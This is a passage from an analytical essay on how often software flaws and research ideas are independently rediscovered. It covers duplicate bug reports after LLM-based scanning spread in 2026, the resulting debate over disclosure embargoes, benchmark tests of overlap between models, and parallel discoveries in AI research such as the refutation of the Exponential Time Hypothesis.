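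Lawfare's analysis leaned towards keeping flaws secret. It argued that if the agencies' experience resembled BUSBY's, the government's process for reviewing flaws could be working properly even if it disclosed very few. It also noted that the study didn't cover theft. Outsiders had recently obtained hacking tools from both the NSA and the CIA, and a theft can expose many flaws at once, even if others would rarely have rediscovered them.

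In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) drew the opposite conclusion from the uncorrected July figures. They combined these with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA keeps secret, and suggested that rediscovery of those flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues dropped this calculation from the October revision because nobody outside the government knows how the NSA's flaws differ from those in public trackers, but they still wanted the government to reconsider its disclosure standards.

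A little evidence comes from the NSA's own collection. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked some of the agency's tools, and others had already found and fixed one of the five serious flaws in the leak. That is a rate of 20 percent, but with only five flaws the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent, and the five may not be typical of what the agency holds.

How long the government plans to keep a flaw secret matters at least as much as which study it believes. In BUSBY's data, less than 1 percent of a stockpile becomes public in a typical 90 days, but about half of all exploits become public within five years of their discovery. That favours using a flaw briefly and then reporting it. Short delays look riskier in Chrome's data, where most second reports came within a month. The first few weeks of secrecy may therefore be the most dangerous for a flaw that many people could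 find.

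## Duplicate bug reports since AI tools spread

In 2026 maintainers of many open-source projects described a steep rise in reports of security flaws, and several said different people kept reporting the same ones. They attributed this to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can now find flaws in a program's code with little human help. Hardly any counted the duplicates, so their accounts are difficult to compare with the earlier rates of up to 22 percent.

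### What the maintainers saw

On 3 April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. Tarreau said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, but the extra reports were worthless AI output. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, and most were correct. Two people also now reported the same bug every day, using different, or only slightly different, tools, which Tarreau called "something that never happened before".

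Other maintainers soon described the same thing on oss-security, a public mailing list. On 29 April Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw during its embargo, when the finder and the maintainers keep it confidential while they fix it. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied the next day that duplicate kernel reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

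On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools." In the same announcement, which LinuxBot's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* reproduces, he complained that people spent their time telling reporters that a flaw had already been fixed a week or a month earlier. Those reports arrived too late to count in a rate like Herr and colleagues'. The reporters had missed a public fix, much as American scientists missed translated Soviet papers.

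On 21 May, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, said he thought people were reporting maybe a third of its valid security bugs more than once. That would be higher than any of the rates for browsers and phones before AI tools spread, but it is only an impression, and he gave no time limit. He also said the invalid reports were "all invalid in their own ways". If he is right, the duplicates aren't simply LLMs making the same mistakes, because then the invalid reports would match too.

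Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, April 2026) describes "very detailed duplicates" that he thought people couldn't have written unaided. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had risen from under 5 percent to about 15 percent, so the number of correct reports had grown about sixfold. People from more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. By May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*, curl was getting more than one report a day.

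The curl team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg expected a rush when it reopened, with more duplicates than usual, since a month without reports gives several people time to find the same flaw. At the May rate, about 30 reports could have been waiting. But on 8 August Stenberg reported only seven in the first week, one of them a new vulnerability, and in his next update he described the rate as still "rather low". People apparently hadn't been saving up their finds, and they may have gone to other projects instead, since Stenberg saw no slowdown on his other security teams. The number of reports a project gets therefore depends on whether people want to report there, as well as on how many could find its flaws.

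One reporter on oss-security, writing as ROI AI, disputed that duplicates were common. This person had sent a dozen reports to OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of OpenStack's flaws had two reporters each and the rest had one, a quarter of all reports would be repeats, and the chance of finding no repeats in a dozen reports would be about 3 percent. If one flaw in ten had a second reporter, the chance would be about 32 percent. The dozen reports are therefore some evidence against a rate as high as Bagnall's, at least for OpenStack. The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages, because an overloaded team may not have checked for duplicates yet, and a first reporter may never hear about the second.

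### More finders and more flaws

Public records confirm that many more people are finding flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) analysed the CVE list, a numbered public catalogue of known flaws. It gained 89,749 flaws from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987. People or groups with no earlier credit received 70 percent of the credits, up from 51 percent in 2025, after their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

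These counts cover only successful finders, so they leave out many searchers. Only 43 percent of the 2026 records name a finder. Someone who reports a flaw second may get no credit, so the people most relevant to a rediscovery rate are the most likely to be missing. Experienced researchers who adopt a new name also look like newcomers.

Software makers have been searching too. The number of records they issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while the number from outside organisations such as bug bounty programmes rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from LLMs so far. When a company's own scan has already found a bug, an outsider's report of it can become a duplicate without anyone being added to the list of credited finders.

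The CVE list can't supply a duplicate rate either, because it is meant to list each flaw once, however many people report it. Several names on one record could belong to independent finders or to a team. Ozment had the same problem and had to write to people to solve it.

Lbath and colleagues found no sign that the supply of flaws is running out, although repeated discovery of the same flaws might suggest it. From July to October 2026, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. This comparison covers only records that give the flaw's age, which are most of the kernel's records but only 2 to 3 percent of those for other software. If some flaws are easier to find than others, people could keep finding the same ones without the supply running out.

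Some practitioners expect the surge to end once LLMs have searched all the existing code. It could, but a high duplicate rate is weak evidence that it will end soon.

### What raised the number of duplicates

Duplicates could have become more common because more people were searching, because their tools were more alike, or because many flaws suddenly became findable. An invented example shows how well the records can distinguish these causes. In it, each tester finds one flaw at random from those within reach.

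| Situation | Different flaws found | Share found more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 testers, 1,000 findable flaws | 49 | 2% |
| 150 testers, the same 1,000 flaws | 139 | 7% |
| 50 testers whose tools reach only a third of the flaws | 46 | 7% |
| 150 testers, 3,000 findable flaws | 146 | 2% |

More testers and more similar tools raise the duplicate rate equally, but only more testers raise the number of different flaws found. Since that number more than doubled in 2026, similar tools can't fully explain the higher duplicate rate. The last row shows that a larger supply of flaws doesn't raise the rate by itself, because it gives the extra testers more places to look.

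The growth in reports could explain the kernel's daily duplicates even if the tools were no more alike than before. Any two reports that arrive before a fix can match, so the number of matches grows with the square of the number of reports. Tarreau's figures imply roughly 20 times as many reports, and therefore about 400 times as many matches. A list that now gets one duplicate a day would previously have had one every 13 months, which is rare enough to forget. If the number of findable flaws had also grown 20 times, the list would previously have had a duplicate about every three weeks, and Tarreau would surely have noticed. This rough calculation treats all flaws as equally easy to find and assumes that fixes took as long before as they do now.

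A sudden supply of newly findable flaws can still cause duplicates if some are easier to find than others. When a better model comes out, everyone who runs it on the same program is likely to find the easiest of these flaws first. In earlier years, somebody would usually have reported an easy flaw before many others could find it. The surge in reports of old, serious flaws fits this explanation, since those flaws had survived a decade of human review and automated testing. But most of that surge reflected the general rise in reports, and the share of old flaws among the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

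News of one flaw also prompts people to look for similar ones, as it may have done before Heartbleed. Stenberg's posts from October and November, including *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describe an "army of AI-using researchers" who feed each newly announced flaw and its fix to their models to find related mistakes. They will often be checking the same few lines of code in the same week.

The effect of the tools' similarity on duplicates is harder to estimate. The maintainers who blame it judge mostly by how the reports read, and few reporters name their model. Only 2,290 CVE records from 2026, about 2.5 percent of that year's total, name an AI system as the finder. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give several models the same code and compare the bugs they find.

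Worse, the models may pass flaws from one user to another. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, worried that companies train their models on users' conversations, so that a flaw one person finds becomes easier for the next person to find. Duplicates that arose this way wouldn't be independent. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, later passed on colleagues' estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. If that's right, such training can't explain duplicates that arrive within days.

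Slower fixes would also give second finders more time, but the evidence on whether fixes have slowed is mixed. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' finds to software makers, the yearly median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Chrome fixed flaws credited to AI systems in 16 to 26 days, faster than it fixed those in other outside reports. Volunteer projects are further behind. By November, their maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 165 of the 3,216 reports sent to them directly by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Some of those reports were recent, but other people can still report any flaw that remains unfixed.

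### The argument over embargoes

An embargo on disclosing a bug commonly lasts up to 90 days. Lbath and colleagues point out that this practice is based on the assumption that discovery is rare, since secrecy protects users only from attackers who haven't found the flaw.

Stanley started the oss-security discussion on 28 April by asking whether to give up on embargoes and treat every LLM-found flaw as easy for others to find. Jacob Bachmeyer answered that maintainers should consider such flaws "already publicly known", because asking any LLM a similar question will get a similar result.

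Tarreau agreed and wrote that "embargoes now play against security". He had begun to release fixes immediately, leaving unneeded details out of the public description. He thought a determined attacker doesn't need the best model, because they can run a small one several times.

Stanley also had practical reasons for working in public. The number of reports was overwhelming OpenStack's private process, and people were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were pasting confidential reports into public LLM services for help with the fixes. If the reports were public from the start, many more people could help.

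The main objection is that publishing a flaw helps attackers who haven't found it. Some of Stanley's colleagues argued that LLM searches are still slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could repeat one amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money can find any flaw. Bagnall's estimate partly supports them. If a third of Samba's flaws have a second reporter, two thirds have no known second finder, and immediate publication would reveal those to every attacker.

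Bagnall also argued that LLMs make it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, so it is more important that everyone installs the fix at the same time. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model wrote browser exploits from public fixes within hours. Yves-Alexis Perez objected that quiet releases hide security fixes from the people who package software for others, who then miss some of them. ROI AI was dismayed that OpenStack had made public a serious flaw that ROI AI found, and would not have reported it had it known OpenStack would do so.

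Duplicate reports from well-meaning researchers give only a rough idea of how often attackers find a flaw during its embargo, which is the deciding question. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. If attackers were finding many more flaws before publication, a larger share of the catalogue's entries should date from on or before the day the flaw became public. Lbath and colleagues found that this share stayed between 24 and 30 percent from 2022 to mid-2026, with no trend. That is evidence against treating every LLM-found flaw as already known to attackers, although the catalogue includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

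One exception came in October 2026, when three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended. The attackers may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from a leak.

A shorter embargo would keep much of the benefit. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and those finders appeared at a steady rate, about 3 percent of flaws would have one within the first week. The true figure is probably higher, since second reports tend to come early, but a fix within days would still avoid most of the risk.

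Projects have chosen different rules. The kernel project's documentation now says to treat bugs found with AI as public, and Torvalds called them "pretty much by definition not secret". Samba had changed little as of May. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept more serious ones private, as Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*. He accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use the less serious flaws, but his team could no longer cope with the reports alone.

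The curl project has also let Anthropic scan its code, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five and classed most of the rest as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. If so, the one email replaced many future duplicate reports.

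## Controlled tests of whether language models find the same things

The maintainers who received duplicate bug reports in 2026 didn't know how many people were searching their code, which models those people used or how many flaws were left to find. In a controlled test, researchers choose a set of known flaws, give the same code to a chosen number of models and record which flaws each one finds. They also record which flaws each model misses, which public bug records leave out.

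### Ten models and 95 flaws

The largest such test comes from AISLE, a company that develops AI systems for finding software flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten smaller, cheaper models could find 95 published flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The models searched versions of the code that still contained the flaws.

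Each model received the one to seven files involved in a flaw, typically about 900 lines in all, so it didn't have to work out where to look. It received no description of the flaw. In half of the runs, the model first wrote a short security briefing about the code and could search the rest of the project, a step the researchers call context. In every run, the model then reported up to five suspected flaws, and several rounds of review removed the weak ones. A larger model judged the remaining reports without knowing which model had written them. It gave credit only if a report identified the same code, the same cause, the same conditions for an attack and the same harm. Each model examined every flaw four times with context and four times without, for a total of 7,600 runs.

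The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in its four passes with context, and the worst found 38. All ten models found the same 21 flaws, and all ten missed another 11.

These two counts are far from what ten independent searchers would produce if every flaw were equally easy to find. The chance that all ten find a given flaw would be the product of their success rates, 65/95 × 62/95 × … × 38/95, or about 0.0019. Over 95 flaws, that gives an average of 0.2 flaws found by all ten. Multiplying the failure rates in the same way gives an average of 0.03 flaws found by none of them.

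Differences between programming languages explain some of the gap. The median model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript, 63 percent in PHP and 31 percent in C. If every model had matched those rates, and flaws within a language were equally easy to find, the expected counts would rise, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

| | All flaws equally findable | Flaws differ only by language | Actual count |
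|---|---|---|---|
| Found by all ten models | 0.2 | 3 | 21 |
| Found by none | 0.03 | 1 | 11 |

So either some flaws are much harder to find than others even within a language, or the models are not independent, or both. We can't tell which from the counts. Suppose any competent searcher would find 21 of the flaws, none could find another 11, and each model has a 48 percent chance of finding each of the other 63. Ten independent models would then produce almost exactly these results. But the results would look the same if the 21 flaws were obvious only to language models, because their developers had trained them on similar code. Five of the ten models come from OpenAI and two from Google, and all ten worked from the same instructions.

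The test measures a flaw's difficulty by how many of these models missed it, so it can't separate difficulty from similarity between the models. To separate them, researchers would need to test a different kind of searcher, such as human reviewers or fuzzers, on the same 95 flaws.

There are only hints about whether the flaws that are easy for models are also easy for people. Flaws in longer files were harder for the models to find, which is probably true for people as well. But Simecek and colleagues say these projects had already had years of human review and fuzzing, so at least some of the flaws that were easy for the models had not been easy for people. An AI system originally found all 95 flaws, so the set probably leans towards flaws that AI systems are good at finding.

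### Repeating one model or mixing several

The test gives clearer evidence about repeated runs of the same model. With context, the average model found about 51 flaws in four passes, and a single pass typically found about 35 of them (68 percent). If the passes had been independent and all flaws equally easy to find, four passes would have found about 80. Under those assumptions, only about 1.7 passes would have been needed to find 51.

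Some flaws are easier to find than others, which must explain part of this too, but apparently not all of it. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each scanner an overall strength and each flaw an overall difficulty. Repeated passes by one scanner on one flaw agreed more often than strength and difficulty alone could explain. Each scanner therefore seems to have strengths and blind spots that the others don't fully share.

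This is why mixing models helps. Together, one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, even though three of them were weaker than the best, GPT-5.6 luna. Four passes of GPT-5.6 luna found 65 and cost $128, while twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. The gain is real but small, so the models still find many of the same flaws.

Other tests suggest that repeated runs agree most on the clearest findings. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with those of a conventional scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. Of the 158 findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs of the same configuration. Of the 161 findings that the scanner did not report, 80 appeared in only one run.

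*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a similar split in ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Of the findings backed by several of the model's judgments, 73 percent appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16 percent of those backed by only one. Two people who run the same model on the same code should therefore expect to duplicate each other's strongest findings and differ on the doubtful ones.

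However, agreement doesn't prove that a finding is correct. In one of the JavaScript projects, all 25 Claude runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query, but the code only printed the query and never ran it. Bagnall's impression was that invalid reports to Samba were all invalid in different ways, but these 25 runs all made the same invalid report.

### Six flaws linked to Claude Mythos

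Models had much less success in a smaller test from May 2026. Anthropic had published accounts of flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model found in widely used systems software. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) selected six of these flaws that had enough public evidence to check a model's answer. They gave three other models the right files and three attempts to find each flaw.

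GPT-5.5 found two of the six, one on all three attempts and the other on two. Claude Opus 4.7 found one, on a single attempt, and Kimi K2 found none. The Claude result may come from an older model, because the identifier listed in the methods is dated May 2025 and appears to be that of Claude Opus 4.

The one flaw that two models found was the easiest to see. FreeBSD's authentication code copied data into a 128-byte space without checking the data's length, which an attacker could choose. One of the four flaws that every model missed was in FFmpeg, a library for playing video. FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mark an empty entry in a table, but an unusual video could make it give a real entry the same number. Each line of this code looks harmless, so a searcher has to connect several to see the problem.

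Models found the flaw in 3 of 18 model-flaw pairings in this test, or 17 percent, compared with 54 percent in HoF-Bench. Differences between the tests could explain the gap. All six Mythos flaws are in C, where the median HoF-Bench model found only 31 percent of flaws. The rules were also stricter. A HoF-Bench model could report up to five suspected flaws in each of four passes, whereas David and Gervais asked for a single finding per file on each of three attempts. A model got no credit for reporting a real flaw if it wasn't the target. GPT-5.5 found a third Mythos flaw this way, while being tested on another in the same file.

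Six flaws is also a small sample. Finding two of six is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4 to 78 percent, so the two tests may not disagree.

The failed attempts contain some evidence of similarity. David and Gervais describe the attempts on the FFmpeg table as settling on the size of a memory allocation in one function, and those on a Linux flaw as settling on a neighbouring system call. The ease of finding the real flaws can't explain why the attempts settled on these candidates. But these may be the most suspicious-looking lines in the file, and a human reviewer might have stopped at the same places.

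### Duplicate research ideas

Research ideas are harder to compare than flaws because two proposals can overlap without being the same. Si, Yang and Hashimoto made an early attempt in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in AI research, showing it the titles of its earlier ideas so that it could avoid repeating them. Software then scored each pair of ideas for similarity, with 1 meaning identical, and an idea counted as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 with any earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 percent, were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas had almost stopped growing by the end.

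The 5 percent depends heavily on that rule, because each new idea had to differ from every idea before it. If one in 1,000 pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8 by accident, a new idea compared with 2,000 earlier ones would have a 14 percent chance of being counted as distinct. How the ideas are generated also matters. In *Nova*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got 3.4 times as many unique new ideas by having the model plan what to read between rounds.

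*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) later tested whether different models also repeat each other. The study gave 25 models each open-ended request 50 times, then examined the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about 8 different models. They would have come from one if each model had resembled only itself, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The models' answers therefore overlap substantially, but the models are still distinguishable.

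Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request look alike even when their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used. This is a serious problem for the threshold, but it doesn't remove the effect, since pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. They mainly dispute whether this similarity is permanent. Less common metaphors already appeared among the answers, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

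Science shows the same pattern. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models published papers and asked for new hypotheses extending those papers. They measured the variety of a set of answers as the number of completely different answers that would be equally varied.

| Source of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
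|---|---|---|
| One model | 2.9 distinct | 2.6 distinct |
| Ten different models | 3.6 distinct | 3.1 distinct |

Switching models added variety, but much less than one might expect from ten supposedly separate searchers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports a similar pattern for general questions in many languages. The average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model and 0.75 between answers from different models.

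*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared ideas from nine models with those in 11,683 published papers. For each paper, the models received the earlier work it seemed to have built on. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. For the two models whose ideas were tested for similarity, the ideas scored 0.83 against each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78 against the idea in the actual paper.

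*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that people published in 2026. The models could read only papers published up to 2025. Each proposal or paper was scored by how little it shared with its closest neighbours. Human papers scored 84 to 88 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 to 19 percent when it chose its own topics, but 52 to 63 percent when the researchers assigned topics and let it consult earlier proposals. K2 Horizon came close to the human level under the same conditions. Much of the repetition therefore comes from starting many runs in the same place, and users can change where the runs start.

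The proposals rarely matched the human papers, on average at 18 percent of the rate at which those papers matched each other. Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals from two models by a factor of between 3.8 and 17, but the match rate levelled off well below the rate among human papers. The models often chose the same problems as people but seldom the same approach. A match between two AI-generated proposals is evidence that other users of AI are close to the idea, but much weaker evidence that a human rival is.

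### What a thousand runs are worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information a group of similar answers contains, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to AI agents. If N runs agree with one another to a degree ρ (rho), where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means always, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent runs. However large N becomes, the result can't exceed 1/ρ. Ten hypotheses that count as 2.6 to 2.9 distinct ones imply a ρ of roughly 0.3, so a thousand would be worth only 3 or 4.

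That figure assumes ρ stays the same as runs are added. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that redundancy rose with the number of agents, which would make the true figure lower. But on maths problems with numerical answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that ρ fell as they added separate runs of a small model. Their fitted curve implies that 30 runs are equivalent to about 5 independent ones, and that 1,000 would be equivalent to about 13 if the curve holds that far. Some of the variety between runs comes from different wrong answers.

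| Task | Measured | Estimate for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses extending one paper | 10 runs gave 2.6 to 2.9 distinct ones | 3 to 4 |
| Maths problems | 30 runs were worth about 5 | About 13 |
| Research ideas on one topic | 4,000 ideas included about 200 distinct ones | At most 200 |

By these estimates, a thousand identical runs of one model produce about as much variety as between a few and 200 independent searchers. The first two estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, and the third could be too low if the similarity rule rejected distinct ideas.

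However, the variety of a model's outputs doesn't measure its chance of finding one particular thing. If a model finds a certain flaw on every run, 999 more runs add nothing to the first. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance on each run, a thousand runs are as likely to find the flaw as Price's 1,000 men are to pick a given apple. If it can't find the flaw, more runs don't help. In the Poisson model, running one system many times greatly raises μ for the ideas it finds often and leaves μ near zero for the ones it can't find.

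A thousand real users should find a wider range of things than a thousand identical runs, because they bring different code, instructions and interests. The assigned topics in *IdeaTaste* suggest that these differences could matter more than which model they use. But most of that advantage disappears when everyone gives the same model the same file and asks it to find security flaws, as many of the people reporting bugs in 2026 probably did.

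## Parallel discoveries in AI research

Competing AI teams have several times published nearly the same idea within days of each other, though nobody has measured how often this happens. How much such a case shows about the number of people searching near an idea depends on how close in time the discoveries were, how similar the ideas are, and how strong the evidence is that neither team knew of the other's work. The discoveries closest in time often had the same trigger, such as a rival's announcement or a talk about an open problem.

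### Two older cases

A neural network learns by adjusting many numbers called weights. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the network's output, one layer at a time. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed it again in a 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described a version in 1985, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous.

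The dates resemble those for Mendel's laws, with early discoveries that few people noticed and then several close together. By the mid-1980s, more people were interested in neural networks, and computers had become fast enough to train small ones. Either change could have caused the later discoveries to cluster.

The variational autoencoder is a cleaner case. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes data, such as a picture, into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from the code. In the variational version the code is partly random, which lets the network produce new pictures. But backpropagation can't pass through a random draw. The solution is to write the code z as

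z = m + s × ε

where the network calculates m and s, and ε is random noise from outside. The network can then learn m and s in the usual way, because the randomness no longer depends on them.

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* 27 days later. Both papers used the reparameterization trick to train the same kind of model. Twenty-seven days is very little time to derive a method, run the experiments and write them up, and Kingma and Welling describe the other team's work as independent in their revised paper.

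### Three pairs from 2025

On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies released models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5. Both companies used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both also left out techniques that many researchers thought necessary, including a search through trees of possible steps and a second network that estimates how well an attempt is going.

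Without that second network, a training system needs another way to measure whether an answer was better than expected. Both teams had the model answer the same problem several times and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. DeepSeek also divided these credits by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns them into 1.73 and −0.58.

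DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning, whereas Moonshot began with them. Moonshot's model also handled images, and its training penalised needlessly long answers.

DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, but the evidence that they reached the idea independently is weak. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 130 days earlier. It hid the model's full reasoning but revealed that reinforcement learning had produced the model's ability to reason, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek had also published the group-average method in February 2024, so Moonshot's researchers could have read about it. The shared date also has an ordinary explanation, because both companies had reason to publish before the approaching Lunar New Year holiday.

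Four weeks later the same two companies published similar ways for models to process long documents with less computation. A standard language model compares each new word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. Moonshot's method, MoBA, divides the text into blocks, summarizes each block as an average, and compares each word only with the words in the blocks whose summaries match it best. If the text has 128 blocks of 500 words and the method picks four, it compares a word with 2,000 others instead of 64,000. DeepSeek's method, NSA, also picks blocks by their summaries, but it combines the result with a coarse view of the whole text and a close view of the most recent words.

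DeepSeek posted its paper on 16 February, and Moonshot posted one with the same core idea but a different design on 18 February. Two days is too short for one team to have copied the other's published work. But researchers had already published methods that pick out relevant blocks, such as Quest in 2024, which both papers discuss. The new step was to train a model with the selection built in from the start or early on, and both companies had good reason to try it because they sold long-document services.

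The third pair is the weakest example of a discovery. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model on 21 July. Each model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and scored 35 out of 42 points.

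The two-day gap is uninformative because the olympiad fixed the date for everyone. The companies also said little about their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they had found the same ideas. Both systems failed on problem 6. If each had missed one problem at random, the chance of both missing the same one would have been one in six, but problem 6 was also the hardest for the human contestants. The two results are good evidence that the companies had similar abilities at the same time, but they provide hardly any evidence about how the companies developed those abilities.

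### Two users of one model

Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two papers on unclonable encryption, submitted three hours apart in July 2026, whose proofs were found with the same AI system. Unclonable encryption aims to encrypt a message in a quantum state so that nobody who intercepts it can split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is revealed. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions, and both new papers gave an efficient scheme without those assumptions.

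Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one paper. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, from two University of California campuses, wrote the other. Both papers credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches and checked and redirected it after each one. Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built at UCLA in which AI models propose and criticise solutions.

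Neither side had seen the other's proof. Ragavan sent the new proof to a friend, who turned out to be Ananth's student and was in a meeting with Ananth about the other proof. But earlier that month, Ragavan and Sahai had both heard a speaker pose the question in a talk at a research institute in Berkeley, and OpenAI had only just released the model. So both sides had gained the question and the means of answering it at about the same time.

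Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. That failure is useful evidence because historical lists nearly always omit such attempts. Ragavan was searching near the idea both times, and the most obvious change was the new model. The three-hour gap was therefore probably not caused by the field becoming more crowded.

The number of people who might have made the discovery is also unclear. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it." If everyone at a 100-person talk does that, the talk creates up to 100 searchers overnight. But if they all use the same model, the tests of repeated runs suggest that they amount to far fewer than 100 independent searchers.

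### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The largest case concerns satisfiability, the subject of Cook's and Levin's parallel discovery in the 1970s. In the version called 3-SAT, the task is to find values for n true-or-false variables that meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. If it is true, better methods could shrink the exponent, but it would still grow at least in proportion to n.

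OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. In the Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that OpenAI announced its proof first and Anthropic released its paper later. Both papers appeared on 26 October. In Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the journalist James McCallef quotes Anthropic's statement that its model found the algorithm on 16 October, "with 14M output tokens and no human input", and reports that OpenAI's model found one the same day.

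| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Releases solutions to 372 other open problems | |
| 16 October | Its model finds a fast algorithm, as Novaknown reports | Its model finds a fast algorithm, by the company's own account |
| 26 October | Announces the refutation | Releases its own paper later that day |

A report in *Science* also supports OpenAI's date. It said that the first version of the company's proof was unreadable and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The paper is dated 25 October, so the first version would date from about the 15th or 16th.

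#### How similar the two results are

Both papers give the same running time for the new algorithm:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

Apart from a constant factor hidden by the O, the exponent is n times log log n / √log n, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million variables, 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for any positive c, however small, which contradicts ETH.

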